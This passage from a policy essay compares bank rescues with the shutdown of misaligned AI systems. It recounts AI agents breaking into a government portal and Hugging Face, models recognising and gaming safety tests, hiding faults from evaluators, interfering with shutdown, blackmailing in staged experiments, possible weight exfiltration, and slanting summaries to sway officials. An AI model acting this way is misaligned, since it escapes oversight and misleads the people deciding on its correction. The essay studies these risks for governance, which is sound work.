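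- **10 September, 2.42 am.** OpenAI emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm.** Agency staff found the email during a daily check.
- **15 September.** Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline at 6 pm.
- **19 September.** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.

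Almost 89 days passed between the break-in and the closure of the portal. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Services Australia then took less than six days to act, about 6 per cent of the total. Even if it had acted as soon as the email arrived, the portal would have stayed open for 83 days after the break-in.

OpenAI said it spent the four-week delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. But it still wrote in its email that, as far as its review could tell, the model had not accessed any credentials. It later said that the model had. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated the earlier version. Officials who decide early may have to rely on information that turns out to be wrong, and in this case waiting four weeks did not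 prevent that.

Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. In November the government accepted a review recommending that officials consider deadlines for reporting such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself created no duty to report.

### Fast damage and slow detection

| Interval | Silicon Valley Bank | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
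|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hours | A few days at Hugging Face, about nine at OpenAI | Up to eight weeks at OpenAI, and four more before it told Australia |
| Decision | Less than a day to close the bank, about three days to guarantee all deposits | No halt after the June alert, five and a half hours after the July one | Five and a half days from OpenAI's email |
| Effect | Customers reached their money on Monday | OpenAI blocked new runs within a day and shut down the last model version after ten | Agency closed the portal that evening |
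| Recovery | Sale to another bank two weeks later | OpenAI restarts work case by case under new controls | Minister asked for the data to move to a newer site |

The damage at Hugging Face spread quickly, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors tried to withdraw most of its deposits in about the same time, so these cases don't fit the claim that AI crises are simply faster. The largest difference is in detection. A bank run appears at once in the single ledger where the bank records what it owes. An agent's break-in may appear only as a few odd lines in the logs of billions of agent runs, and the developer doesn't have to pay out anything when it happens.

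Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI has cut the time attackers take to exploit a newly found software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a politician's summary, and the article does not explain how anyone measured the change. Even if the figure is right, it concerns how quickly damage can start once someone has found a flaw. That makes slow detection more worrying, because more can happen before anyone looks.

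Both AI incidents were over before OpenAI knew about them, so even a government with a perfect plan for rescuing or closing the company could not have used it in time. For harm that ends within days, spending money on detection probably does more good than spending it on quicker decisions. OpenAI claims that the monitoring software it has since installed, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, detection could come before the harm. But OpenAI made this claim when it already knew what the software had to find, and the next misaligned system may behave differently.

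A catastrophe might be easier to notice than these incidents were. Hospitals would report a failure of their own systems long before anyone at the provider read the logs, just as Hugging Face found the intruders before OpenAI did. But the comparison leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so the known cases may make detection look quicker than it usually is. Two incidents at one company, which became public for related reasons, can't establish how quickly such incidents are usually detected.

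They are also weak evidence of how long a government would take to switch off a service that millions of people use, because OpenAI stopped internal tests and no customer lost anything. The June order on Fable 5 is a closer comparison, and Anthropic carried it out in less than five hours. The engineering was fast in both cases, but finding every place where a model was running took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research models and locked up their weights by 23 July, then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on the 29th.

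### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could eventually find that version because it was on the company's own computers. Nobody has reported that weights left the company in either incident. If weights had left, the third interval might never have ended for the outside copies, because whoever decides to switch off a model can do so only on machines they can reach.

By a rough estimate, copying a large model could take minutes or a few hours. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes, and one a tenth as fast in a little over two hours. At either speed, the copying would have finished within the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and its first attempt to stop the runs.

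A developer can lengthen that time considerably by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At 10 million bits a second, the same copy takes more than nine days. OpenAI now plans to watch for unusually large transfers from its research systems, which would also help. These controls have to be in place before the emergency, because an official who takes over can cut the connection but can't undo a finished transfer.

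A central bank can replace money that leaves a failing bank, but officials who want to stop a leaked model have to find every copy. Running a large model takes many expensive chips, so officials might find some copies through the companies that rent out computers. They could not be sure of finding them all, and a hostile government with its own data centres would have no reason to cooperate.

Copies can also protect the people who depend on a model. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, whose developer lets anyone download the weights, and ran it on its own machines. No provider could have withdrawn that copy during the emergency. A hospital with its own copy of a sound model could likewise keep using it if officials shut the provider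 down. But if researchers later found that the model was misaligned, neither the developer nor a government could switch off every downloaded copy.

### Deciding before the facts are in

The weekend guarantee at Silicon Valley Bank kept the bank running and gave the FDIC two weeks to sell it. After an alarm about a misaligned AI system, an official would have to stop the system to gain time, because it would otherwise keep acting while experts investigated. An official who knew the bank precedent might instead promise to keep the service on during the investigation.

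Whether the time is worth buying depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. Let *a* be the chance that the system is doing serious damage, *x* the hourly harm from stopping a system that turns out to be safe, and *y* the hourly harm from leaving a dangerous one on. Stopping during the investigation does less expected harm if

*a* × *y* > (1 − *a*) × *x*, which means *a* > *x* / (*x* + *y*).

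The length of the investigation multiplies both the hourly harm of stopping a safe system, *x*, and the hourly harm of leaving a dangerous one running, *y*, so urgency does not by itself favour either choice. If *x* is 1 and *y* is 9, officials should stop the system once they think the chance of real damage is above 10 per cent. If hospitals depend on it and *x* is 20, they should wait until the chance exceeds 69 per cent. But if a dangerous system also has a 1 per cent chance each hour of leaking its weights, and a leak would do harm of 10,000, that adds 100 to *y* and lowers the threshold for the same hospitals to about 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a harm that nobody can reverse favours stopping early.

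On 27 June *x* was close to zero, because no customer was using the models in the test. By this rule even a small suspicion should have been enough to stop the test, but OpenAI's staff let it run. So people may keep a suspect system going even when they would lose almost nothing by stopping it and nobody outside is pressing them to continue.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default for its own training and testing after the most severe alerts. Monitoring software pages staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers.

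The same rule would be harder to apply to a public service. If only one alert in a hundred is real, stopping the service at every alert would interrupt customers 99 times for nothing, and staff would learn to ignore the alerts. Half an hour of checking might remove most of the false ones. For the alerts that remain, a provider could first stop the riskiest uses, such as agents that work unattended with access to other companies' systems, and keep answering ordinary questions.

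The harm from stopping also changes from hour to hour. A clinic might manage on paper for a morning but not for a week, which favours halting immediately, then switching to an older model if the investigation drags on. Other harms come at the start, for instance if an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system. A provider would need to know in advance which tasks it cannot safely interrupt, because 30 minutes is too short to work that out.

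## The AI system's own influence on the decision

The rules in the earlier sections assume that officials measure an AI system and then decide whether to switch it off. A misaligned system may affect both steps, because it may behave differently when tested and may have written advice that the officials read. A bad mortgage, by contrast, loses the same amount whether or not a bank examiner reviews it, and it has no aims that keeping the bank open would serve.

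### Bankers hide things too

But the people who run banks sometimes hide losses, so a fair analysis has to compare the AI system with a bank's managers as well as its loans. Lehman Brothers is a well-documented case for testing that comparison.

Before its collapse, Lehman used a transaction called Repo 105 to look less indebted at the end of each quarter. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities stay among the bank's assets and the cash it must repay counts as debt. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and, relying on a London law firm's opinion, recorded a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the securities back.

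Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4, so its assets are 25 times its capital. If it moves 10 of assets out of its accounts in this way and pays off 10 of debt, the ratio falls to 22.5 for the few days that matter. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman, reported in 2010 that the bank had moved about $50 billion at the end of its second quarter of 2008. Lehman told investors that its net assets were 12.1 times its capital, but without Repo 105 the figure would have been 13.9.

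A bank can also look safer on the day people inspect it, and an AI provider's managers could hide a fault just as Lehman's executives hid debt. The cases still differ once officials remove the managers. A bank's assets can't conceal anything themselves. This was true of the securities Lehman disguised, and Valukas could reconstruct the transactions from records after the bank had gone. It was also true of Continental's bad loans when the FDIC replaced the bank's managers in 1984. A receiver who dismisses an AI provider's board still has the model, and if the model was concealing something, it may continue to do so under the new management.

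Bankers also fear prison and lawsuits, and some object to what their bank is doing. Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive, warned senior managers about the bank's accounts in May 2008. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so officials have less reason to expect one copy to report another, though a different developer's model might.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Repo 105 depended on knowing the inspection date. The nearest equivalent in an AI model is evaluation awareness, which means recognising that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study published in September 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), reports that an early version of an experimental OpenAI model showed evaluation awareness in 2 per cent of cases, and a later version from the same training run showed it in 20.6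 per cent. The training was meant to make the model more capable, and nobody had set out to teach it to spot tests.

Researchers usually count such cases by reading the model's written reasoning, so they miss any in which the model recognises a test without writing that it has. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability more directly by giving 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asking them to tell the two apart. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and each commercial developer's newest model scored highest in its family. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the results leave open whether they act on it unprompted.

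Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level in a few months. OpenAI acknowledges more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the joint study with Apollo, researchers edited models' reasoning and watched for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they added them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) also reports that special training cut covert actions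 by its o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the same training raised evaluation awareness, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests. OpenAI concedes that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

Other researchers found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. In a quick November experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling models that the task measured their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers a single artificial task. If the result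 holds up, the effect may be recent, and older studies would not have detected it.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it comes across while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), even though they mentioned being tested far more often in the tests than in real use.

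Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its score substantially. Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models and matched the tests to real cases only approximately.

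Test results that depend on what a model infers the examiner wants are a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests, even when they make the model look worse. The purpose of an official safety review is easy to guess, so the results there may well make the model look safer than it is.

### What a passing score is worth

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is misaligned. They have a test that catches a misaligned model 90 per cent of the time and never fails a sound one. Let *m* be the chance of misalignment before the test and *d* the chance that the test catches it. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned is

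*m*(1 − *d*) / (*m*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *m*).

If the prior chance of misalignment, *m*, is 10 per cent and the test's detection rate, *d*, is 90 per cent, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 1.1 per cent. But if a misaligned model recognises four in five tests and behaves well in those, the detection rate falls to 18 per cent.

| What officials know | Chance that the system is misaligned |
|---|---|
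| No test yet | 10% |
| Passed one test that no model recognises | 1.1% |
| Passed one test that a misaligned model recognises 80% of the time | 8.4% |
| Passed ten such tests, with recognition a matter of luck each time | 1.5% |
| Passed ten tests, if 80% of misaligned models recognise every test and the rest none | 8.2% |

Repeated testing makes up for evaluation awareness if models recognise tests only by chance. It does almost nothing if some models recognise every test, and a supervisor who sees ten passes can't tell which is the case. The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem is real. Unlike a loan, a model can perform better because it is being assessed, so an AI counterpart of the 2009 bank stress tests would reassure people less.

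A bank supervisor who suspects another Repo 105 can ask for daily balances instead of quarter-end ones. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor real use, which OpenAI does alongside its tests. But officials can monitor real use only while the system is running, and they have to decide whether it should run. Monitoring may also have blind spots. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may understand the company's monitoring better than its researchers believe.

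Tests still provide some information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores in Hsu and Arnesen's test tended to do better in real use. Such a ranking can help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but an official deciding on a rescue needs to know whether one particular system is safe enough, which she can't learn from a ranking.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable. An auditor who can't form an opinion on a bank's accounts may also decline to give one, and investors treat that as a warning. Officials could likewise treat a declined assessment as a failed one. But if they applied that rule strictly, every advanced model might soon fail, including the one that customers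 were supposed to move to.

### Shutdown and blackmail experiments

The evidence that models resist being switched off comes almost entirely from staged situations. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

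Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused, because they had been told to finish the problems and also warned of a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. When the two researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering with it. This makes a drive for self-preservation a poor explanation of Palisade's results. The finding is less comforting for someone running a shutdown, because real instructions also conflict, and a system with a thousand unfinished tasks has been told to finish each of them.

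Anthropic's blackmail experiment, also from 2025, put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement, and such a stark choice is rare in a real office. In a variant of the experiment, however, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1 per cent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was a test. If Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail because it thought the scenario was staged, one would expect a higher rate in the runs it called a test.

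Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. But the test had been widely known for months by then, and developers can train against the behaviour it measures. In an experiment Hobbhahn describes, researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model from that autumn. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Its good record may therefore have depended partly on detecting that it was being tested.

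Anthropic has also warned investors about such behaviour. Its draft prospectus lists attempts to "resist shutdown", attempts to hide or manipulate information, and conduct "resembling blackmail", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which draws on a Reuters report. The draft also describes models' possible awareness of tests as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the warning in the public version is about advanced future systems and does not claim that Claude behaves this way now.

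A company selling shares has legal reasons to mention every danger it can think of, and Anthropic's prospectus has about 90 pages of them. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist. The remark about testing deserves more weight, because the company is admitting a current weakness in its own work.

Open resistance looks like the least pressing of these worries for now. A provider's engineers control the machines, and accounts of Fable 5's withdrawal in June mention no obstruction by the model. Apollo Research judged in late 2025 that the OpenAI models it had tested were unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming (*Scheming research*). That judgement is a year old and concerns models that OpenAI has since replaced, but nobody has reported a model keeping its own public service running against orders.

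### Persuading the people who decide

A system that can convince the officials who give the engineers their orders doesn't have to defeat the engineers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of them at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

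In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

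| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They did not improve significantly after two further practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence.

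AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

These results don't transfer directly to an official deciding whether to close a provider. The participants were paid volunteers, while an official has colleagues and critics who argue the other side. AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure how well they can persuade and are not evidence that a model would do so to protect itself.

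The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again 5 to 10 months later. This fading is little help in an emergency, where officials decide within days and may not be able to reverse the decision. It matters more in a long rescue, because officials who review the rescue every few months would need persuading again each time.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems encouraged people to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so people who change their minds don't necessarily act on it. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In a rescue, that would mean the AI system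 getting officials who already lean towards keeping it on to act, which is easier than converting the ones who want it off.

The system could also influence officials who never argue with it about its future. Suppose a ministry's AI assistant runs on the suspect model, and an official asks it to summarise a long incident report. The full report would have led her to put the chance of serious damage at 15 per cent, but the summary plays down two paragraphs and she puts it at 8. She leaves the system running, because the earlier rule for stopping during an investigation had a threshold of 10 per cent in its simplest example. A small slant like this changes the decision only when the evidence is close to the threshold, but officials most want advice in those cases.

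Investigators will find it hard to avoid using AI. Hugging Face, for example, relied on AI agents to analyse the July attack. Officials could use another developer's model for such work, check its main claims against the original records, and insist on short written answers. Short answers reduce the risk that the model will sway officials but don't remove it, because even the model limited to human length and speed was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

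### Whether the system has to want anything

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, an American magazine about technology and the environment, finds little evidence that the agents in cases such as the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, although words such as "resist" and "conceal" suggest that they did. Its two writers disclaim any special expertise in AI. The agents had learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, switched off its usual safeguards and secured the test environment badly. The essay adds that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

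This is a persuasive account of where the behaviour came from, and Anthropic's research partly supports it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how the company trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks it could find. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" and escape to the internet when someone urged it to. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment. This looks like a habit tied to being graded, and it is hard to reconcile with a general wish to be free.

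A safety review carried out before a rescue is also a graded task, so a model that has learned to do whatever earns a good grade has an incentive to look safe during it, whether or not the model has any preference about what happens afterwards. If it passes, officials leave it running. The system can therefore influence the decision without wanting to stay in use, as long as it responds to its examiners in ways that tend to keep it running.

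Such behaviour can arise without any intention. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warm manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o's training had favoured answers that people liked, which gave users a reason to want it back. Developers also choose between versions of a model partly by their test results, so they may keep a version that hides a fault over one that shows it.

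Whether the system acts from volition or habit still affects what officials should expect next. If the behaviour is a habit, it should appear mainly in situations like those that rewarded it, and engineers can look for it there and train it away. A system with a stable aim of staying in operation might find another way to avoid shutdown each time engineers blocked one, and would get better at this as it became more capable. The sceptics' evidence suggests that habit explains the incidents so far. Officials who accept that evidence can reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of serious damage, but they still can't take a passed test or a reassuring summary from the suspect system at face value.

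The Breakthrough paper also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks instructions to solve a problem. The first case is better described as misuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something that neither OpenAI nor any user had intended, and officials can recognise that without settling what the agents' goals were.

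The stopping date suggested earlier for a period of forbearance could also help limit the suspect model's influence. Once officials have settled the terms, a persuasive summary from the model in the final week is less likely to sway them. They would have to write those terms without the model's help and have people who don't use it judge the evidence.

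## The political pressures that banks and AI providers share

Officials who set terms for a suspect AI system also have to think about voters, the provider's customers and rival countries, as bank supervisors do. These pressures depend on who suffers from a stoppage and who takes the blame for it, so they are much the same whether the hazard is insolvency or misalignment.

### Who loses when a service stops

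Imagine that stopping a risky AI service would cost 200 hospitals $1 million each and spare 100 million people an average loss of $5. The stoppage would cost $200 million and save $500 million. Every hospital would have good reason to send someone to the capital to object, but few people would give up an afternoon to save $5. Many of the people who gained would never know it, because the accident that would have harmed them didn't happen. Similarly, when a bank fails, large depositors each have enough money at stake to lobby, while the cost of a delay is spread across taxpayers.

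Votes in the US House of Representatives in 2008 suggest that politicians pay close attention to concentrated groups. *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2009), a draft of an article published in 2010, examines two laws passed in response to the crisis. The first, from July, offered up to $300 billion of government insurance for renegotiated mortgages. Almost every Democrat supported it, so the study concentrates on Republicans, who voted 45 for and 149 against.

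Republicans from districts with more mortgage defaults were more likely to vote yes, by 12.6 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the default rate. Two results count against the explanation that poorer districts simply elect a different kind of Republican. Defaults on credit cards and car loans, which the law did not address, made no difference to the vote. Votes also tracked the rise in mortgage defaults between 2005 and 2007 rather than the level in 2005, and few politicians change their beliefs in two years. The effect was roughly twice as large in the most closely fought districts.

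House members responded to defaults even when a fairly small share of their constituents was affected. They responded most strongly once about 3.5 per cent of the people with a credit record in their district were in default, which is roughly 13,700 people. The average winner in a House election led by 80,000 votes, so reversing the result would have required about 40,000 voters to change sides, roughly three times the number of defaulters. This rough calculation leaves out neighbours whose houses lost value, but it suggests that some 14,000 people in a district who rely on an AI service could influence their representative, provided they know that a vote in Congress would hurt them.

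### Blame and the election calendar

An official can lose her job only once, however large the disaster. Suppose that stopping an AI system would do 100 units of harm and bring her 5 units of blame. If she leaves it running, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm and bring her 10 units of blame, because she would have to resign.

| | Expected harm | Expected blame |
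|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | 100 | 5 |
| Leave it running | 1,000 | 1 |

If she cares only about her career, she leaves the system running, even though this does ten times as much expected harm. She is like the shareholders in the earlier example, who could lose no more than their investment. If the disaster comes after she has left office, she may escape blame altogether. The invented numbers exaggerate the problem, since most officials care about more than their careers. A bank supervisor would face the same incentive.

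Elections can help test whether such incentives affect decisions, because the blame for closing a bank hurts politicians most just before a vote. In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Brown and Dinç (2005) studied large private banks in 21 major emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed during the seven years covered. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. The difference remained after accounting for the economy and each bank's condition. Since an approaching election doesn't make a weak bank healthier, the most likely explanation is that politicians delayed acting.

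Some governments can choose their election dates and might pick a time when the banks look healthy, so a low failure rate before an election could simply reflect the choice of date. Liu and Ngo (2014) avoided this problem by studying elections for American state governors, whose dates nobody sets to suit the banks. They found that a bank was about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before such an election. The reduction was twice as large in states where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature, which suggests that politicians influenced when banks failed. Failure rates alone don't show whether politicians delayed closures or found real help for the banks.

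Politicians also delay rescues. In Germany, they were about 30 per cent less likely to put taxpayers' money into a distressed savings bank in the year before an election. A politician who wants neither to close a bank nor to pay for its rescue can leave it alone, which attracts less attention than either.

Nobody has comparable data on AI providers. If officials behaved in the same way, a fault discovered five months before an election might go uncorrected until after the vote. At the 1 per cent monthly chance of serious damage used in the earlier examples, the delay alone would carry about a 5 per cent risk of such damage.

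### Two votes on the 2008 rescue

On Monday 29 September 2008, the House voted 228 to 205 against letting the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to rescue the financial system. Share prices then had one of their largest one-day falls on record. That Friday, the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171. Mian and colleagues count 59 members who switched sides between the votes, 58 of them to yes.

Members were more likely to switch if more of their constituents worked in finance or had defaulted on a mortgage. Democrats were also more likely to switch if their districts had more households earning over $200,000 a year, the households most exposed to falling share prices. This fits the idea that a visible loss changed votes. But the revised law also raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and added tax breaks, and some members may have switched because of those changes.

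Campaign money mattered as well. In the study's model, a member votes yes if

*b* × C + *c* × S − *a* × I > *e*,

where C is the constituents' interest in the law, S is the industry's support for the member, I is how conservative the member is, and *e* is a random term for everything else. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* come from the voting data. For the October vote, an increase of one standard deviation in (the logarithm of) past contributions from the financial industry went with a rise of 6 percentage points in the chance of a yes.

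Past contributions from banks did not predict the votes of the 24 members who were about to retire. They should have if banks were just giving money to politicians who already agreed with them. The difference suggests that the other members were thinking about paying for their next campaign. But 24 is a small group, and Mian and colleagues are cautious about calling the link causal.

The study also found politicians who were hard to move. For the July mortgage law, it estimated the effect of the default rate on a Republican's vote as

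21.7 − 29.0 × I.

For a Republican with the average score of about 0.55, each percentage-point rise in the default rate increased the chance of a yes vote by 5.75 points. A rise of one standard deviation, or 1.9 percentage points, therefore increased it by about 11 points. The same rise increased it by 21 points for a Republican one standard deviation less conservative, and by close to zero for one who was one standard deviation more conservative. Contributions affected the October vote in a similar pattern, though that result weakened with more controls. Mian and colleagues conclude that strong convictions can partly commit a politician against intervening, even in a crisis.

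### Promises that are hard to keep

Bernanke doubted that governments would keep a promise never to rescue anyone again. If a collapse would cost 100 and a rescue 20, keeping the promise costs an extra 80 when it is too late to make the company more careful. The government might keep its word to protect its reputation for the next crisis, but a company that expects it to give way will discount the promise from the start.

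OpenAI has already had a small version of this argument. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's spending on computers. She quickly took the idea back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the government should not guarantee or bail out companies, and that the market would deal with it if OpenAI's bets went wrong. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, also ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other developers would replace any that failed.

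OpenAI had meanwhile written to the White House asking for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. The Decoder treats this as a contradiction, but a loan guarantee for a factory that makes electrical equipment would not rescue OpenAI from its creditors. The retraction is good evidence that asking for a rescue was embarrassing in 2025. It is not much evidence of what either side would do in a crisis, because the promise was easy to make while investors were still eager to lend. Sacks's argument also depends on rivals being able to take on a failed developer's customers in time.

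The most important promise officials can make about a misaligned system is to switch it off. They may intend to stop any dangerous model, but when the time comes, each further delay may look less harmful than stopping at once, as in the earlier example where the replacement was late. A developer who expects officials to delay has less reason to prevent the fault.

Congress partly solved this problem for banks after the savings and loan crisis. A 1991 law requires regulators to put a bank into receivership, in most cases within 90 days, once its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. Delay is now harder to defend because anyone can compare the bank's capital ratio with the limit. Officials have no such measure for misalignment, so the nearest substitute would be the fixed stopping date suggested earlier.

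### A government that owns shares

OpenAI and the Trump administration spent over a year discussing a government stake in the company, The Decoder reports. The shares could go into a fund that paid American citizens directly. The two sides had set no terms when the article appeared, but President Trump said the public could "essentially become a partner".

In *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, opposes a deal that would give the government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. He values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's last private valuation of $852 billion. He argues that the government would profit from the success of OpenAI's models while also deciding which ones it may release. Voters could easily check the share price but would find it hard to judge how well the government regulated the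 company.

Mukunda expects this to matter most before elections. The Obama administration guaranteed a loan to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that later failed, and Republicans attacked the administration for it in the 2012 campaign. The same loan office had backed Tesla, but Tesla's success earned the administration little credit. A government with a permanent stake in OpenAI would therefore have a strong reason to prevent a visible loss. OpenAI would also get protection early. By Mukunda's account, it lost roughly $21 billion from operations in 2025 on about $13 billion of revenue, and had $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over the following eight years.

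The money would give the government only a weak incentive to avoid a halt. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by 30 per cent, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $12.8 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of annual federal spending. Mukunda's argument is about politics rather than the budget, and he gives no example of a shareholding that made a regulator lenient. Politicians could even learn from Solyndra to avoid such investments.

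The terms of a stake would also matter. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would transfer half the shares of the largest AI companies to the public, with voting rights and board seats. Mukunda thinks this would be even worse, because a government that owned part of every AI company would favour the whole industry. But directors appointed by the state might hear about a dangerous model early and could vote to withdraw it. With a small, non-voting stake, officials would have the same worry about the share price but no additional way to act on a fault.

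### Help that isn't cash

Governments also find it hard to refuse help to disaster victims or damaged industries. A company that expects such help may take too little care, a problem economists call charity hazard. According to Trout, charity hazard requires both a disaster large enough to make the government respond and an industry that the government considers critical. He thinks frontier AI meets the first condition until researchers can rule out the catastrophes they warn of, and is getting closer to meeting the second.

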